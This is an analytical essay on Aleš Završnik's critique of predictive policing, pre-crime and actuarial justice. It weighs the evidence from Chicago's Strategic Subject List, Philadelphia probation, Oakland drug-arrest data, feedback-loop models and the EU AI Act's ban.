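# Aleš Završnik's critique of predictive policing and pre-emptive, actuarial justice

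## Who Završnik is and how his argument developed

Aleš Završnik is a Slovenian criminologist who studies how information technology changes policing, courts and punishment. He directs the Institute of Criminology at the Faculty of Law in Ljubljana and is a full professor of criminology at the faculty, according to GOV.SI's *Dr. Aleš Završnik*. His central claim is that algorithmic prediction moves criminal justice away from responding to proven offences and towards managing people and places by their estimated risk. He has also helped to write rules for the technology. According to IDSF's *Speaker Profile*, he worked with the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body, on its 2018 ethical charter for artificial intelligence in courts.

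### The terms and their owners

Predictive policing is the use of statistical forecasts to choose places or people for police attention. Završnik (2017) uses a wider definition from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which covers any analytical technique, especially a quantitative one, that identifies likely targets for police intervention, prevention or the investigation of offences. He also includes programs that gauge public mood from social media. This breadth makes his critique harder to test, because a finding about burglary maps is a poor guide to software that scores tweets.

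Many of the newer programs use machine learning, in which software derives its prediction rule from past examples. Završnik's account of the technique is not always reliable. Završnik (2020), in *Criminal justice, artificial intelligence systems, and human rights*, writes that the core idea of one variety, active learning, is to "eliminate humans from the equation". Yet in his own description the program selects unlabelled examples for a person to label, so the method reduces human labour but still requires it. This error does not undermine his legal argument, which depends on whether a defendant can see the reasons for a decision, but he does tend to describe technologies as removing people when they still need them.

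Pre-crime means intervention that officials justify by an offence they expect someone to commit. The word comes from Philip K. Dick's science fiction. Lucia Zedner brought it into criminology with "Pre-crime and Post-criminology?" (2007), in which she described a shift from a society that responds to crime afterwards, through trial and punishment, to one that treats crime as a risk and tries to prevent it.

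Actuarial justice is criminal justice that sorts people into risk groups and manages the groups, as an insurer does. The concept is credited to two American scholars, Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon. In "The New Penology" (1992), they argued that the penal system was moving from reforming or blaming individuals to managing dangerous populations at a tolerable cost. Actuarial justice displaces individualised justice, in which people are judged on what they did and the circumstances of their case.

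Bernard Harcourt, a legal theorist, turned that description into an objection. In *Against Prediction* (2007) he argued that even accurate profiling can increase total crime, if the people whom the police watch more closely hardly change their behaviour while the people they now neglect offend more. He added that a society which punishes by prediction ends up fitting its sense of just punishment to whatever it can predict. In 2017 Završnik cited a later essay of Harcourt's on risk as a proxy for race (a proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one), but did not take up the argument about deterrence.

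Few of the labels are Završnik's own. In 2010 he used "actuarial justice", in quotation marks, while summarising Feeley and Simon. "Pre-crime detection" is in the title of a project he led from 2011 to 2013, which the Slovenian research database COBISS lists. He has also written of a "pre-emptive crime paradigm", and "the rise of preventive justice" is a heading in the opening part of Završnik (2010), in *Kriminaliteta in tehnologija*, the volume on crime and technology he edited. He presents "from database to automated justice" as his own phrase, but Amber Marks, Ben Bowling and Colman Keenan had already used a very similar one as the title of a report he cites.

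### The person taken to pieces

Završnik wrote about brain research and crime before he wrote about algorithms. In a review of seven decades of the Slovenian journal of criminology, Završnik (2019) counts his own 2007 article among several that warned against treating findings about the brain as objective knowledge of crime. Criminal courts in India and the United States had admitted "brain fingerprints", supposed traces of memory, as evidence.

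In *The Absence of Body in Cyberspace* (2009), Završnik extended the same suspicion to computers. He wrote that police, courts and prisons are no longer interested in a whole person with a history. They break the person down into attributes that a computer can store, and each agency rebuilds an offender from the attributes that matter to its own decision. He took much of this from the criminologist Katja Franko Aas, who had described a passage "from narrative to database" and called what remained of the defendant a "data-vidual". His examples were sentencing information systems, which show a judge only the factors their designers foresaw, and risk assessment tools, which score how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. His later argument about pre-crime is already there in outline. He says that whether the risky person has actually committed an offence becomes secondary, and that the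 old figure of the "presumptive criminal" returns.

The paper names no particular instrument and reports no cases, so it proposes a thesis without testing it. Završnik also weakens the thesis when he observes in passing that life stories still count in court if the defendant is a police officer or comes from the upper or upper-middle class. If so, the narrative has become a privilege rather than vanished from criminal justice. That is a different complaint, which researchers could check by comparing defendants. He acknowledges that reformers wanted standard instruments to make decisions transparent, consistent and uniform, but he passes over this reason quickly. By 2017 he had moved some way towards the reformers' position. He accepted sentencing aids where they narrowed the differences between courts and led to better reasons for a sentence, but not where they bound the judge.

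Završnik (2010), in *Tehnično nadzorovanje vsakodnevnega življenja*, an article on the technical surveillance of everyday life, added groups and places to his argument. The article reviews theories that try to go beyond Michel Foucault's panopticon, the prison in which inmates discipline themselves because an unseen guard may be watching. Gilles Deleuze contributes the idea that a person can be divided into parts, each of which can become an object of control. Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson contribute the "data double", a second self that institutions assemble from separate streams of records. Feeley and Simon contribute the actuarial part, which Završnik sets out as three changes: a language of probabilities replaces moral description; the aim becomes to identify and manage troublesome groups and keep crime at a bearable level; and the working tools are indicators, projections and simulations.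 The meaning of failure also changes, because a manager can read a high rate of return to prison as proof that control is effective.

He applied this to airport screening, electronic tagging and crime maps. Screeners weigh a passenger's route, luggage, nationality and visible religious symbols, any of which may be completely misleading in a given case. He says that even the people who run such systems do not imagine the method is always right. Crime mapping reduces the problem to a point with a latitude and a longitude. He calls CompStat, the New York police department's system of crime statistics and management, actuarial, even though it relies on officers to read the figures and recognise the patterns. The approach Završnik objects to is therefore older than machine learning, and a better algorithm would not remove it.

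In 2010 Završnik still argues that the individual disappears, but he explains the disappearance differently than in 2009. The earlier paper attributed it mainly to a computer "logic", whereas he now insists that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and cannot transform surveillance unaided. It takes effect within a particular culture, one with faith in markets, a managerial style of government and a security industry with products to sell. The later explanation is better. A computer can store a life story as easily as a risk score, so the technology alone cannot explain why a court would keep only the score.

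In his chapter in the 2010 volume, he asked what was "new" in surveillance, and the project that followed partly answered the question. COBISS's *Annual report 2012* replaces Orwell's Big Brother, who manages the crowd from the centre, with decentralised "small cousins", and the state is now one of several watchers.

### New knowledge, new power

Završnik began working on big data (very large and varied data sets that software searches for patterns) through a project on law that his institute started in 2014. In *Algorithmic Surveillance*, Završnik (2017) united the earlier strands of his work under a common theory drawn from three writers.

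Završnik takes from Foucault the claim that knowledge and power form a pair and change together. The 2009 paper illustrates this most clearly, using the work of the sociologist David Garland. Prisons put offenders in separate cells, where each could be observed, and this made a science of the individual criminal possible. Garland adds that criminology took shape by making its knowledge useful to the authorities that punish. Završnik also draws on Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics, for the point that governments have drawn legitimacy from numbers ever since the modern state arose. Together, these claims lead to an idea found in every period of Završnik's work, that a new way of knowing crime changes the power to punish. Databases now produce risk profiles, much as cells produced the individual delinquent, and officials begin to govern those profiles.

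He supports the claim that big data really is a new kind of knowledge with a list of four doubtful assumptions, which he takes from the geographer Rob Kitchin:

1. The data can capture the whole of the field under study.
2. Nobody needs a theory beforehand.
3. The data speak for themselves, free of human bias and framing.
4. The results carry their meaning with them, so that anyone who can read the chart can interpret them without knowing the field.

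The first and third apply directly to policing, since police files contain the offences that people reported or officers noticed, and predictions based on those files can affect which offences police record next. The second fits less well, because Kitchin was answering enthusiasts who had announced the "end of theory", and not all designers of police software have made that claim. PredPol, a program for forecasting where crime will occur, drew on the explicit theory that a burglary briefly raises the risk of another nearby. Independently of the list, Završnik argues that knowledge that appears free of values and interests is especially attractive to those who punish, because it lets them treat crime as a question of computing power without asking what causes it or whom the response benefits.

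Završnik presents big data as a new scientific paradigm, but in the same pages he calls algorithms only a new language for legitimising a power that mathematics has been used to support for centuries. He never quite resolves this tension. If the second description is right, the remedy is the old controls on official power, and the novelty of the software matters less than he suggests.

Završnik calls the end point of this process "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. He credits the term to the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, though the sociologist A. Aneesh had used it earlier, in *Virtual Migration* (2006). Završnik uses it to mean two things. The first is the power of those who own algorithms, including data companies, states that govern by algorithm, and alliances of the two, all protected by trade secrecy. The second is the removal of the human subject from decisions, because a person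 who decides is a source of uncertainty and possibly of resistance. Publishing the code would partly address the first problem but not the second.

Završnik's evidence for algocracy, or rule by algorithm, is uneven. Much of it concerns the 2016 American presidential election, for which he lists rival explanations, including fake news from Macedonia, paid clicks from Asia and the failure of Ada, the algorithm that guided Hillary Clinton's campaign and underrated rural voters in poorer industrial states. The Ada example counts against his claim, since the algorithm did not rule anyone and campaign staff lost after trusting its bad forecast. The article's example of step counters and calorie trackers supports his case better. They take what holds on average for a population and present it to one wearer as the right way to live. He makes the same objection to risk scores, which can affect a person's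 liberty.

### From surveillance theory to rights

The 2014 project ended with *Big Data, Crime and Social Control* (2018), which Završnik edited. Šarf (2018), reviewing it, counts eleven contributors from law, sociology, psychology and criminology. In June of that year Završnik presented his argument to the Council of Europe in Strasbourg. His slides, *A.I. and Criminal Justice* (Završnik, 2018), compare the vocabulary of criminal law with a newer one. "Person of interest" replaces suspect, accused and convicted; "escalating behavior" replaces criminal behaviour; and a "signature strike" hits someone who matches a pattern, where the law would require an identified person. The comparison shows how a new term can bypass a legal status and the protections attached to it. However, several of the terms come from counter-terrorism and drone warfare, so they are weak evidence about ordinary policing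 or bail hearings. The talk added a checklist of legal protections, from the presumption of innocence to the right to hear reasons. It also kept his argument from nine years earlier about the shift from narrative to database, with automated justice as the next stage.

The 2019 article traced the critique to earlier Slovenian work. Slovenian criminologists had argued since the 1960s about how far science should enter crime control. In 1988, four years before "The New Penology", Renata Salecl described how the welfare state replaces responsibility with insurance and treats accidents as risks instead of looking for fault. Završnik also concludes in the article that social control is never simply good or bad and lies somewhere between control and care. Although he attacks algorithmic knowledge, he defends scientific method as the only thing that keeps humanity from sliding back into a pre-Enlightenment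 world. This defence commits him to judging predictive tools by evidence and leaves open the possibility that some will pass.

By 2020 Završnik was framing his critique in terms of human rights. He described predictive policing as developing in steps from CompStat, whose users assumed that next week would look like last week. Later software recalculates more often and finds more of the patterns itself, but he says both stay on "the surface" of crime and do not address its causes. He quotes the analytics writer Eric Siegel: "prediction trumps explanation". He grants that automated tools have had successes against human trafficking, and he follows automation beyond the police into courts and prisons. He also claims that the newer tools have gone from supporting decisions to making them. Most of his courtroom examples do not show this, because the software gives a score and a judge decides.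 In those cases, the claim depends on how often judges defer to the score.

"Algorithmic justice", published in the *European Journal of Criminology* in 2021, states Završnik's mature position. Its abstract says that mathematics offers "a new language for understanding and responding to crime", but criticises the new tools for "abolishing subjectivity and case-specific narratives" and undercutting the safeguards built into regulation (Završnik, 2021). He follows the same order as in Strasbourg, first explaining how the tools change knowledge about crime, then how acting on that knowledge breaks the rules of criminal procedure.

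His later work focuses more on how courts operate day to day. Završnik (2024) examines the digitalisation of Slovenian justice and compares the benefits its planners expected with the practical difficulties that followed. The study draws on a research project that the Supreme Court of Slovenia commissioned.

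## Acting on risk before an offence

In Završnik's account of pre-crime, police collect arrest records, emergency calls, addresses and sometimes social media posts, and software turns them into a map, a score or a list of names. Officers then patrol the place or approach the person, and no one has to show that this person has committed, attempted or planned an offence. Završnik's 2017 examples include no-fly lists and a London police program that followed 30 sources of information, among them 3.3 million tweets a day, so that officers could talk to residents before discontent became disorder.

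In the same article, Završnik says that someone must still decide whether and how to respond to a forecast, and that a computer cannot "calculate" this decision. His case against pre-crime therefore depends mostly on what officials may do to a person because of a forecast.

### From maps to people

CompStat made commanders answer for crime figures at weekly meetings, and hot spot policing sent extra patrols to the small areas where crime clustered. Završnik treats forecasting software, which predicts where a particular offence will occur on a particular day, as the next phase of hot spot policing. PredPol's makers advertised it as more than hot spot policing, and supporters of such programs hoped to forecast crime as meteorologists forecast storms. Lists of dangerous people apply the same idea to individuals, which is a larger step than the change of software because people, unlike places,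 have rights that a wrong forecast could infringe.

Završnik illustrates the shift from explaining crime to predicting it with the example of a probation service in Philadelphia. Its forecasters found that past offences predicted future ones poorly, while sex, age at the first offence and the intervals between offences predicted them better. Forecasters can use age as a predictor without any theory of why young men offend, though it is not something a probation officer can change.

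*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) adds a practical objection to the moral one. It points out that predictive policing needs both a forecast and a method of prevention, and that a better forecast may not reduce crime. It cites two field experiments with place forecasts. In one, reported by a team that included the software's developers, the program picked risky places better than crime analysts did, and crime fell. In the other, property crime fell no further than under ordinary hot spot policing. A patrol may deter burglars on a corner even if nobody knows why they favour it, but an explanation matters more when the forecast concerns a person, because someone then has to decide whether to offer him a job, warn him or watch him.

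### What the word "suspect" protects

The terms Završnik listed in Strasbourg, such as "person of interest" and "sleeping terrorist", matter legally because using them avoids the word "suspect" and the thresholds attached to it. He sees three principles at risk: the standards of proof, which set how much evidence each intrusion requires; the presumption of innocence; and the principle of legality, which requires legislators to define offences precisely enough for people to know what the law forbids.

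The term "sleeping terrorist" comes from Germany. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched university and residence records for men who resembled the attackers in age, religion and student status, and this resemblance alone was enough to draw the state's attention. The term "person of interest" has spread further, into ordinary policing. Saunders and colleagues report that the Chicago police used it for everyone on their list of people at risk of gun violence.

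However, police have always acted on less than proof. In American law, an officer needs no grounds to patrol a street, or to knock on a door and ask to talk. A brief stop requires reasonable suspicion, an arrest requires probable cause, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A risk score changes none of these thresholds. It mainly affects whom police choose to watch or approach when they need no grounds to do so. Officials use it to evade a standard of proof only if they treat it as grounds for a stop, an arrest or a heavier charge.

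The presumption of innocence is also narrower than Završnik's argument requires. Under the European Convention on Human Rights it protects a person "charged with a criminal offence", which someone on a list usually is not. Završnik reads it more broadly, as a limit on coercion, and says that it collapses if membership of a group known for violence is enough to justify closer surveillance of one member. That is a reasonable moral principle, but courts have reached similar results on other grounds. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that police may run searches like those of 2001 only when there is a concrete danger, and that a general terrorist threat is not enough. In *De Tommaso v. Italy* (2017), an Italian court had put a man under special supervision as a danger to society. The European Court of Human Rights did not regard the supervision as a criminal penalty, so the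 guarantees of a criminal trial did not apply. It still found a breach of his freedom of movement, because the statute did not make clear enough what behaviour counted as dangerous. Precise laws can therefore protect people who are not suspects, though Završnik's appeal to the definition of offences is not quite the right legal basis for that protection.

*Policing the Future* (Gatti, 2025) draws on critical theories of police power to dispute the argument's historical premise that the police once merely reacted to crime and have only recently become proactive. Gatti argues that they have always worked to shape a particular social order. If he is right, predictive policing is less of a break with the past than the word "pre-crime" implies. The history does not settle whether the practice is acceptable, and software does make it much cheaper to watch many people at once.

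### Probation in Philadelphia

Završnik's clearest example of actuarial management is Philadelphia's probation service, which deals with people already convicted of a crime. The service had 295 staff and supervised nearly 50,000 people on average, or about 170 per employee. Its statisticians built a model from 100,000 closed cases and 36 predictors, including age, sex, neighbourhood and criminal record. Before someone leaves prison, the service calculates whether their risk of reoffending within two years is low, medium or high. An officer with low-risk cases supervises up to 400 people, while an officer with high-risk cases supervises only 50.

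This sorting is almost pure actuarial justice, but a weaker example of pre-crime, because the power to supervise comes from a conviction. It probably benefits the low-risk group, who have fewer appointments to keep and fewer chances to break a technical rule, and the public seems to lose little. *Low-Intensity Community Supervision for Low-Risk Offenders* (2010), by Geoffrey Barnes and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Philadelphia that found no significant rise in offending under lighter supervision.

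Any harm falls on people with high scores. In a later Philadelphia trial, Jordan Hyatt and Geoffrey Barnes randomly assigned high-risk probationers to intensive or ordinary supervision. Those under intensive supervision did not offend less, but they absconded, broke technical rules and went to jail more often. So a fairly accurate forecast can still lead to a response that leaves the person worse off. Završnik describes the caseloads but does not separate high-risk from low-risk probationers, and his objection is much stronger for the high-risk group.

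### The Chicago list

Chicago's "heat list", officially the Strategic Subject List, could include people who were not serving any sentence. Završnik describes it as an index of about 400 people likely to be involved in violence, who had ties to offenders but had not necessarily offended themselves. The best-known person on the list is Robert McDaniel. Jeremy Gorner's *Chicago Tribune* report, *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence*, describes how a police commander, Barbara West, visited the 22-year-old's home unannounced. She was cordial but warned him that he would face the consequences if he committed more crimes, and mentioned that she had a folder on him at her office.

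Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation describe a cruder system than the phrase "big data" suggests. For each person with an arrest record, the first version counted how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims, and how many other victims had been arrested with one of their co-arrestees. Analysts counted these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. The result estimated a person's risk of being killed, not of killing anyone. Police staff then reviewed the names and changed some of them using their own intelligence. On 26 March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list.

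The police would not assign people to the list at random, so the researchers built a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who were not on the list but had at least one link to a homicide victim. Some of them had risk scores as high as those of listed people. The researchers then weighted this group to match the listed people on age, race, arrests, police contacts and risk score. Because the weighting relied heavily on relatively few people, the group had the statistical power of about 273 people.

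Over the following year, being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Listed people were, however, about 50 per cent more likely to have at least one recorded street contact with police and, after statistical adjustment, 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The arrest figure is based on only nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group, so its size is very uncertain. The researchers' explanation, which came from the police, is that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, police were treating likely victims as likely culprits, which is the kind of shift between categories that Završnik fears.

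The list did not reduce killings across the city either. After it began, homicides fell by about four a month, but the researchers found a similar drop when they repeated the analysis as if the list had begun in any of the six previous months. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after the list began, three were on it.

The police barely tried to prevent anything with the list. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at CompStat meetings, and in more than two-thirds of the presentations nobody mentioned the list. Commanders had little guidance beyond contacting the people on it. The study therefore shows that a forecast without a plan did not help, but it remains unclear whether a forecast combined with job offers or counselling would have.

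The department later expanded the program, and 399,412 people had scores by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even once for a minor offence, received a score, while someone with a gunshot wound and no arrest record did not. Officers could see the scores whether or not their work required it, and the department shared them with the sheriff and sometimes with prosecutors. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One commander thought about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed 16.3 per cent as confirmed members.

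The advisory also provides better evidence for Završnik's critique than his own article does. The models counted arrests even if a court had acquitted the person or prosecutors had dropped the case. A high score could lead to an official warning visit, and under police rules a person who had received one might face harsher charges at the next arrest. The score could therefore affect a criminal charge, not only patrols and conversations, for which the law requires no suspicion. The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded that the program may have effectively punished people for acts of which no court had convicted them.

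Chicago closed the program on 1 November 2019. NextDraft's *Flaw & Order*, which summarises a later report by Matt Stroud for *The Verge*, says that McDaniel had by then twice been a victim of violent crime. McDaniel told Stroud that neighbours had taken the police visits as a sign that he was an informer. One man's account cannot establish how often this happened, but it describes one way a warning could create the predicted danger.

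### Why most flagged people are false positives

Even an accurate tool will be wrong about most of the people it flags if the event it predicts is rare. Suppose 100 people in a population of 100,000 will commit serious violence. A tool that correctly flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else will flag 90 people correctly and 4,995 wrongly.

| | Will commit serious violence | Will not | Total |
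|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 people flagged, 90, or about 1.8 per cent, will commit serious violence. A flagged person is about 18 times as likely to do so as the average person, so the tool has some use. But an officer who treats a flagged person as dangerous will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

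Završnik's illustration understates the problem. He writes that if 80 per cent of the people in postcode 1000 were involved in crime, it would not follow that a particular resident was. That is true, but no real neighbourhood comes close to 80 per cent, and the lower the rate, the more often such an inference would be wrong. The rate also explains why probation differs from policing the general public. If 5,000 of the 100,000 were going to reoffend, the same tool would flag 4,500 people correctly and 4,750 wrongly, so almost half of its warnings would be right.

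The Chicago figures fall between the two. In the first year, 29 of the 426 people listed, or 6.8 per cent, were victims of a shooting or were arrested for one. The Illinois Institute of Technology, which built the model, later reported that 29 per cent of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large improvement, but about seven in ten were not involved, and the figure combines victims with perpetrators.

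How much the errors matter depends on what happens to the people flagged. The statistician Richard Berk, who worked on the Philadelphia forecasts, has argued that missing a future killer is worse than wrongly flagging a harmless person, and that designers should build this preference into the tool. Saunders and colleagues accept that false positives matter little when the response is cheap and benign, but say they become a serious problem when it is invasive. On the figures in the table, offering counselling to all 5,085 people might be worthwhile, but detaining them would be indefensible, as would quietly recording the flag where a prosecutor will later read it.

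### Risk in Dutch sentencing

If criminal justice as a whole were shifting towards risk management, sentencing should reflect it. In *Sentencing in the Netherlands*, van Wingerden (2014) examined whether Dutch judges were more likely to imprison offenders with a high risk of reoffending, and whether they imprisoned them for longer. The conclusion, as stated in the title of a Leiden Law Blog post, was *No evidence for actuarial justice in judicial decision making in the Netherlands*.

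The study's findings are more mixed than its title suggests. High-risk offenders had a greater chance of a conditional sentence, apparently because judges thought they needed "fixing". But these offenders also tended to have long criminal records, which made a conditional sentence less likely, as if the judges had given up on them. Risk therefore affected sentencing in two opposing ways, one of which favoured rehabilitation, the aim that actuarial justice supposedly replaced. The study doesn't cover police lists or probation caseloads, and it predates much of the software that Završnik discusses. It still counts against any claim that the whole system changes together, since a country can have actuarial policing and fairly traditional judges.

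### The European ban and what it leaves out

European legislators have accepted part of the case against pre-crime. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has forbidden using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit an offence if the prediction rests "solely" on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime, a condition that restores something close to the old requirement of suspicion.

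Because of the word "solely", police may still use a system that combines a profile with other relevant evidence. The Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires documentation, testing and human oversight. Legislators set these requirements to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Software that predicts who will become a victim is also classed as high-risk rather than banned. Chicago's first list would probably have escaped the ban for that reason, even though officers ended up using it to find culprits.

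Forecasts about places also remain legal, which Gatti considers the main defect of the Act. He argues that legislators treated maps as less intrusive because they were thinking about individual privacy, and that forecasts of places and of persons reproduce the same patterns of control and exclusion. He has a point about poor districts, where a patrol map affects residents whether or not it names them. But the distinction is worth keeping, because a map does not give a police commander a file on a particular person.

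Gatti uses Italy to illustrate where Europe is heading. The country's Department of Public Security has announced GIOVE, a predictive system it is developing with a private company it has not named. In September 2025, parliament passed a law that leaves the government to write the rules for AI in policing, with almost no instructions about their content.

The Act does not apply in Britain, where Amnesty International UK, in *Automated Racism* (2025), counted 11 police forces that had used tools to profile individuals or predict their risk of offending. The Ministry of Justice also has a pilot project to predict who will commit serious violence. Erasmus School of Law's *The limits of predictive policing* reports that the project's data include information about addiction, self-harm and suicidal tendencies. The ministry has described the project as research and says that it uses data only on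 people with at least one conviction, a claim that the campaign group Statewatch disputes.

Marc Schuilenburg, a professor of digital surveillance at the school, accepts that forecasts about areas raise fewer concerns than forecasts about individuals. But evaluations of the Dutch police's area forecasting system found no measurable effect on crime. His objection to the British project is partly practical. He asks whether the police would post sixty officers at people's doors if a system named sixty people in Rotterdam as high-risk, and how long the officers would stay. He adds that the public will blame the police for failing to act on a warning, even when acting on it was impossible.

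## Skewed data and the feedback loop

Završnik makes three claims about the data behind police forecasts, usually together. The first is that police records measure what the police do as well as what offenders do. The second is that programs use legally forbidden traits, such as race, indirectly through proxies. The third is that forecasts direct patrols, and the records from those patrols then confirm the forecasts, a feedback loop he calls a vicious circle. A program can have any one of these faults without the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

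### What police records measure

Police records depend more on policing for some offences than for others. Burglary victims have a reason to call the police, if only because insurers ask for a report. Hardly anyone reports their own drug use, so drug records depend mostly on where officers look. In 2020 a Belgian interior minister conceded that "police statistics are first and foremost a reflection of police activity" (quoted in Ferris and Lyall, 2025, *New Technology, Old Injustice*, a report for Statewatch).

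In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac measured the gap for drug offences in Oakland, California. To estimate the number of illegal drug users in each area without police data, they built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographic make-up and combined it with a 2011 national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 two largely non-white and poor areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

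Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at one and a half times the white rate. However, the survey suggested that all these groups used drugs at about the same rate.

The estimate counts where drug users live, which may differ from where they buy or use drugs. Lum addresses this limitation in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), noting that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession. Open-air dealing could still explain part of the concentration, though probably not a 200-fold difference.

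A more serious objection is that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replies that all police data are skewed, either by patrols or by residents' willingness to report. She adds that anyone who trusts crime reports more than arrests must believe that police know equally about offences everywhere but make arrests only in poor and minority districts. But a person could reasonably trust burglary reports because victims make them, and distrust drug records because officers generate them. The Oakland study is strong evidence about drug records but weak evidence about burglary forecasts.

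### Forbidden traits and their proxies

PredPol's founders called it race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. In a segregated city, however, place is closely correlated with race. Završnik adds that a program can infer a person's race or religion from shopping patterns, such as which foods they buy and when. In another of his examples, a bank refuses tenants credit because of their neighbourhood, a data broker flags them, and an employer's software draws on the broker's database. The tenants then miss out on jobs for a reason that nobody can later reconstruct.

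A variable that correlates with race may still be a real predictor. For example, PredPol's theory about repeat burglaries could hold on a street regardless of who lives there. One useful test is whether the variable still predicts the outcome among people of the same race.

Deleting the suspicious variables is not always the best remedy either. Ugwudike (2022), in *Predictive Algorithms in Justice Systems and the Limits of Tech-Reformism*, describes an experiment in which Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp tested two ways of handling the variables in a risk assessment tool that correlate with race. They compared removing these variables with keeping them and adjusting for their influence. The adjustment balanced errors best across racial groups and reduced accuracy only slightly. Designers may therefore have to use information about race to correct for it, which a strict ban on racial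 data would prevent.

Some European police programs used nationality directly rather than through a proxy. Ferris and Lyall found that PAVED, a French gendarmerie program for forecasting burglary and car theft, used 15 social variables, including nationality and immigration data, household income and education. A Spanish police program divided Madrid's residents into nationality groups and calculated a "police contact goal" for each, the amount of patrol time it should receive.

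### The loop in numbers

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 offences in district A and 40 in district B. In each round the police send out 100 patrols, and every two patrols find one offence wherever they go. If the police assign patrols in proportion to the records, 60 go to A and find 30 offences, while 40 go to B and find 20. The recorded totals are now 90 and 60, which is still a 60:40 split, and further rounds will neither worsen nor correct the error.

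If all the patrols go to the top district instead, A gains 50 records a round and B gains none. In the last column of the table, victims also report 25 offences a round in each district.

| District A's share of records | Patrols in proportion | All patrols to A | All patrols to A, plus victim reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Round 1 | 60% | 73% | 68% |
| Round 2 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
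| Round 3 | 60% | 84% | 71% |
| Long run | 60% | towards 100% | towards 75% |

Victim reports weaken the loop, especially when police allocate patrols in proportion to recorded crime, because A's share then moves back towards the true 50 per cent. But this works only if victims in both districts are equally willing to call the police. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test of that condition by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated crime in Bogotá using each district's rates of victimisation and reporting. The forecasts placed fewer hot spots where people reported less, whatever the true level of crime.

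*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop mathematically as an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crime in two areas. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds an offence there, another ball of that colour is added. When the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the share usually settles between 50 and 70 per cent. The result depends on the early records and chance, so it does not reveal that the crime rates are equal.

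A slight difference in crime between the two areas makes the model's outcome far more extreme. If a visit has a 10 per cent chance of finding an offence in one area and an 11 per cent chance in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, with probability 1. This can take a very long time. If each area starts with 50 records, the second reaches a 60 per cent share, on average, only after about 7,000 recorded offences, and two-thirds after about 150,000. A program that discards old records, or always sends patrols to the top-ranked area, would get there much sooner.

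Ensign and colleagues also worked out what happens when victims report crimes. The first area's long-run share, *x*, is

*x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

Here λ is the first area's share of reported crime, and κ is the total weight of reported offences divided by the weighted difference between the areas in what patrols discover. If the rates are again 10 and 11 per cent, victims report at those rates too, and reports and discoveries have equal weight, then κ is 21 and the second area ends up with 53.6 per cent of the patrols, while its true share of crime is 52.4 per cent. The paper is right that reports cannot remove the loop entirely, but in this case they remove nearly all of it. The paper's own remedy, correcting the data before they enter the program, does not require access to the code.

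Lum and Isaac simulated the loop in Oakland by adding 20 per cent to the recorded crime wherever the program sent patrols and feeding the extra offences into the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other areas kept widening. The 20 per cent increase was an assumption, so the simulation shows only what would happen if patrols found more crime. Patrols may also deter offences, which would leave fewer to record and weaken the loop.

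Older methods have the same problem. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol with the simpler density maps of hot spot policing. Patrols grew more concentrated under both. PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of eight set-ups and had the smallest racial gap in police share in five. But the researchers warn that it amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period. In some set-ups the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so the loop does not always work against minorities. Because the simulation counts recorded crimes as the true total, it cannot detect skew already in the records.

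### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined whom officers actually arrested, which simulations cannot show. It used arrests from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Random assignment determined whether the boxes came from an algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

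The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the boxes also had more reported crime on those days. Arrests per reported crime fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent in one division and hardly changed in the other two.

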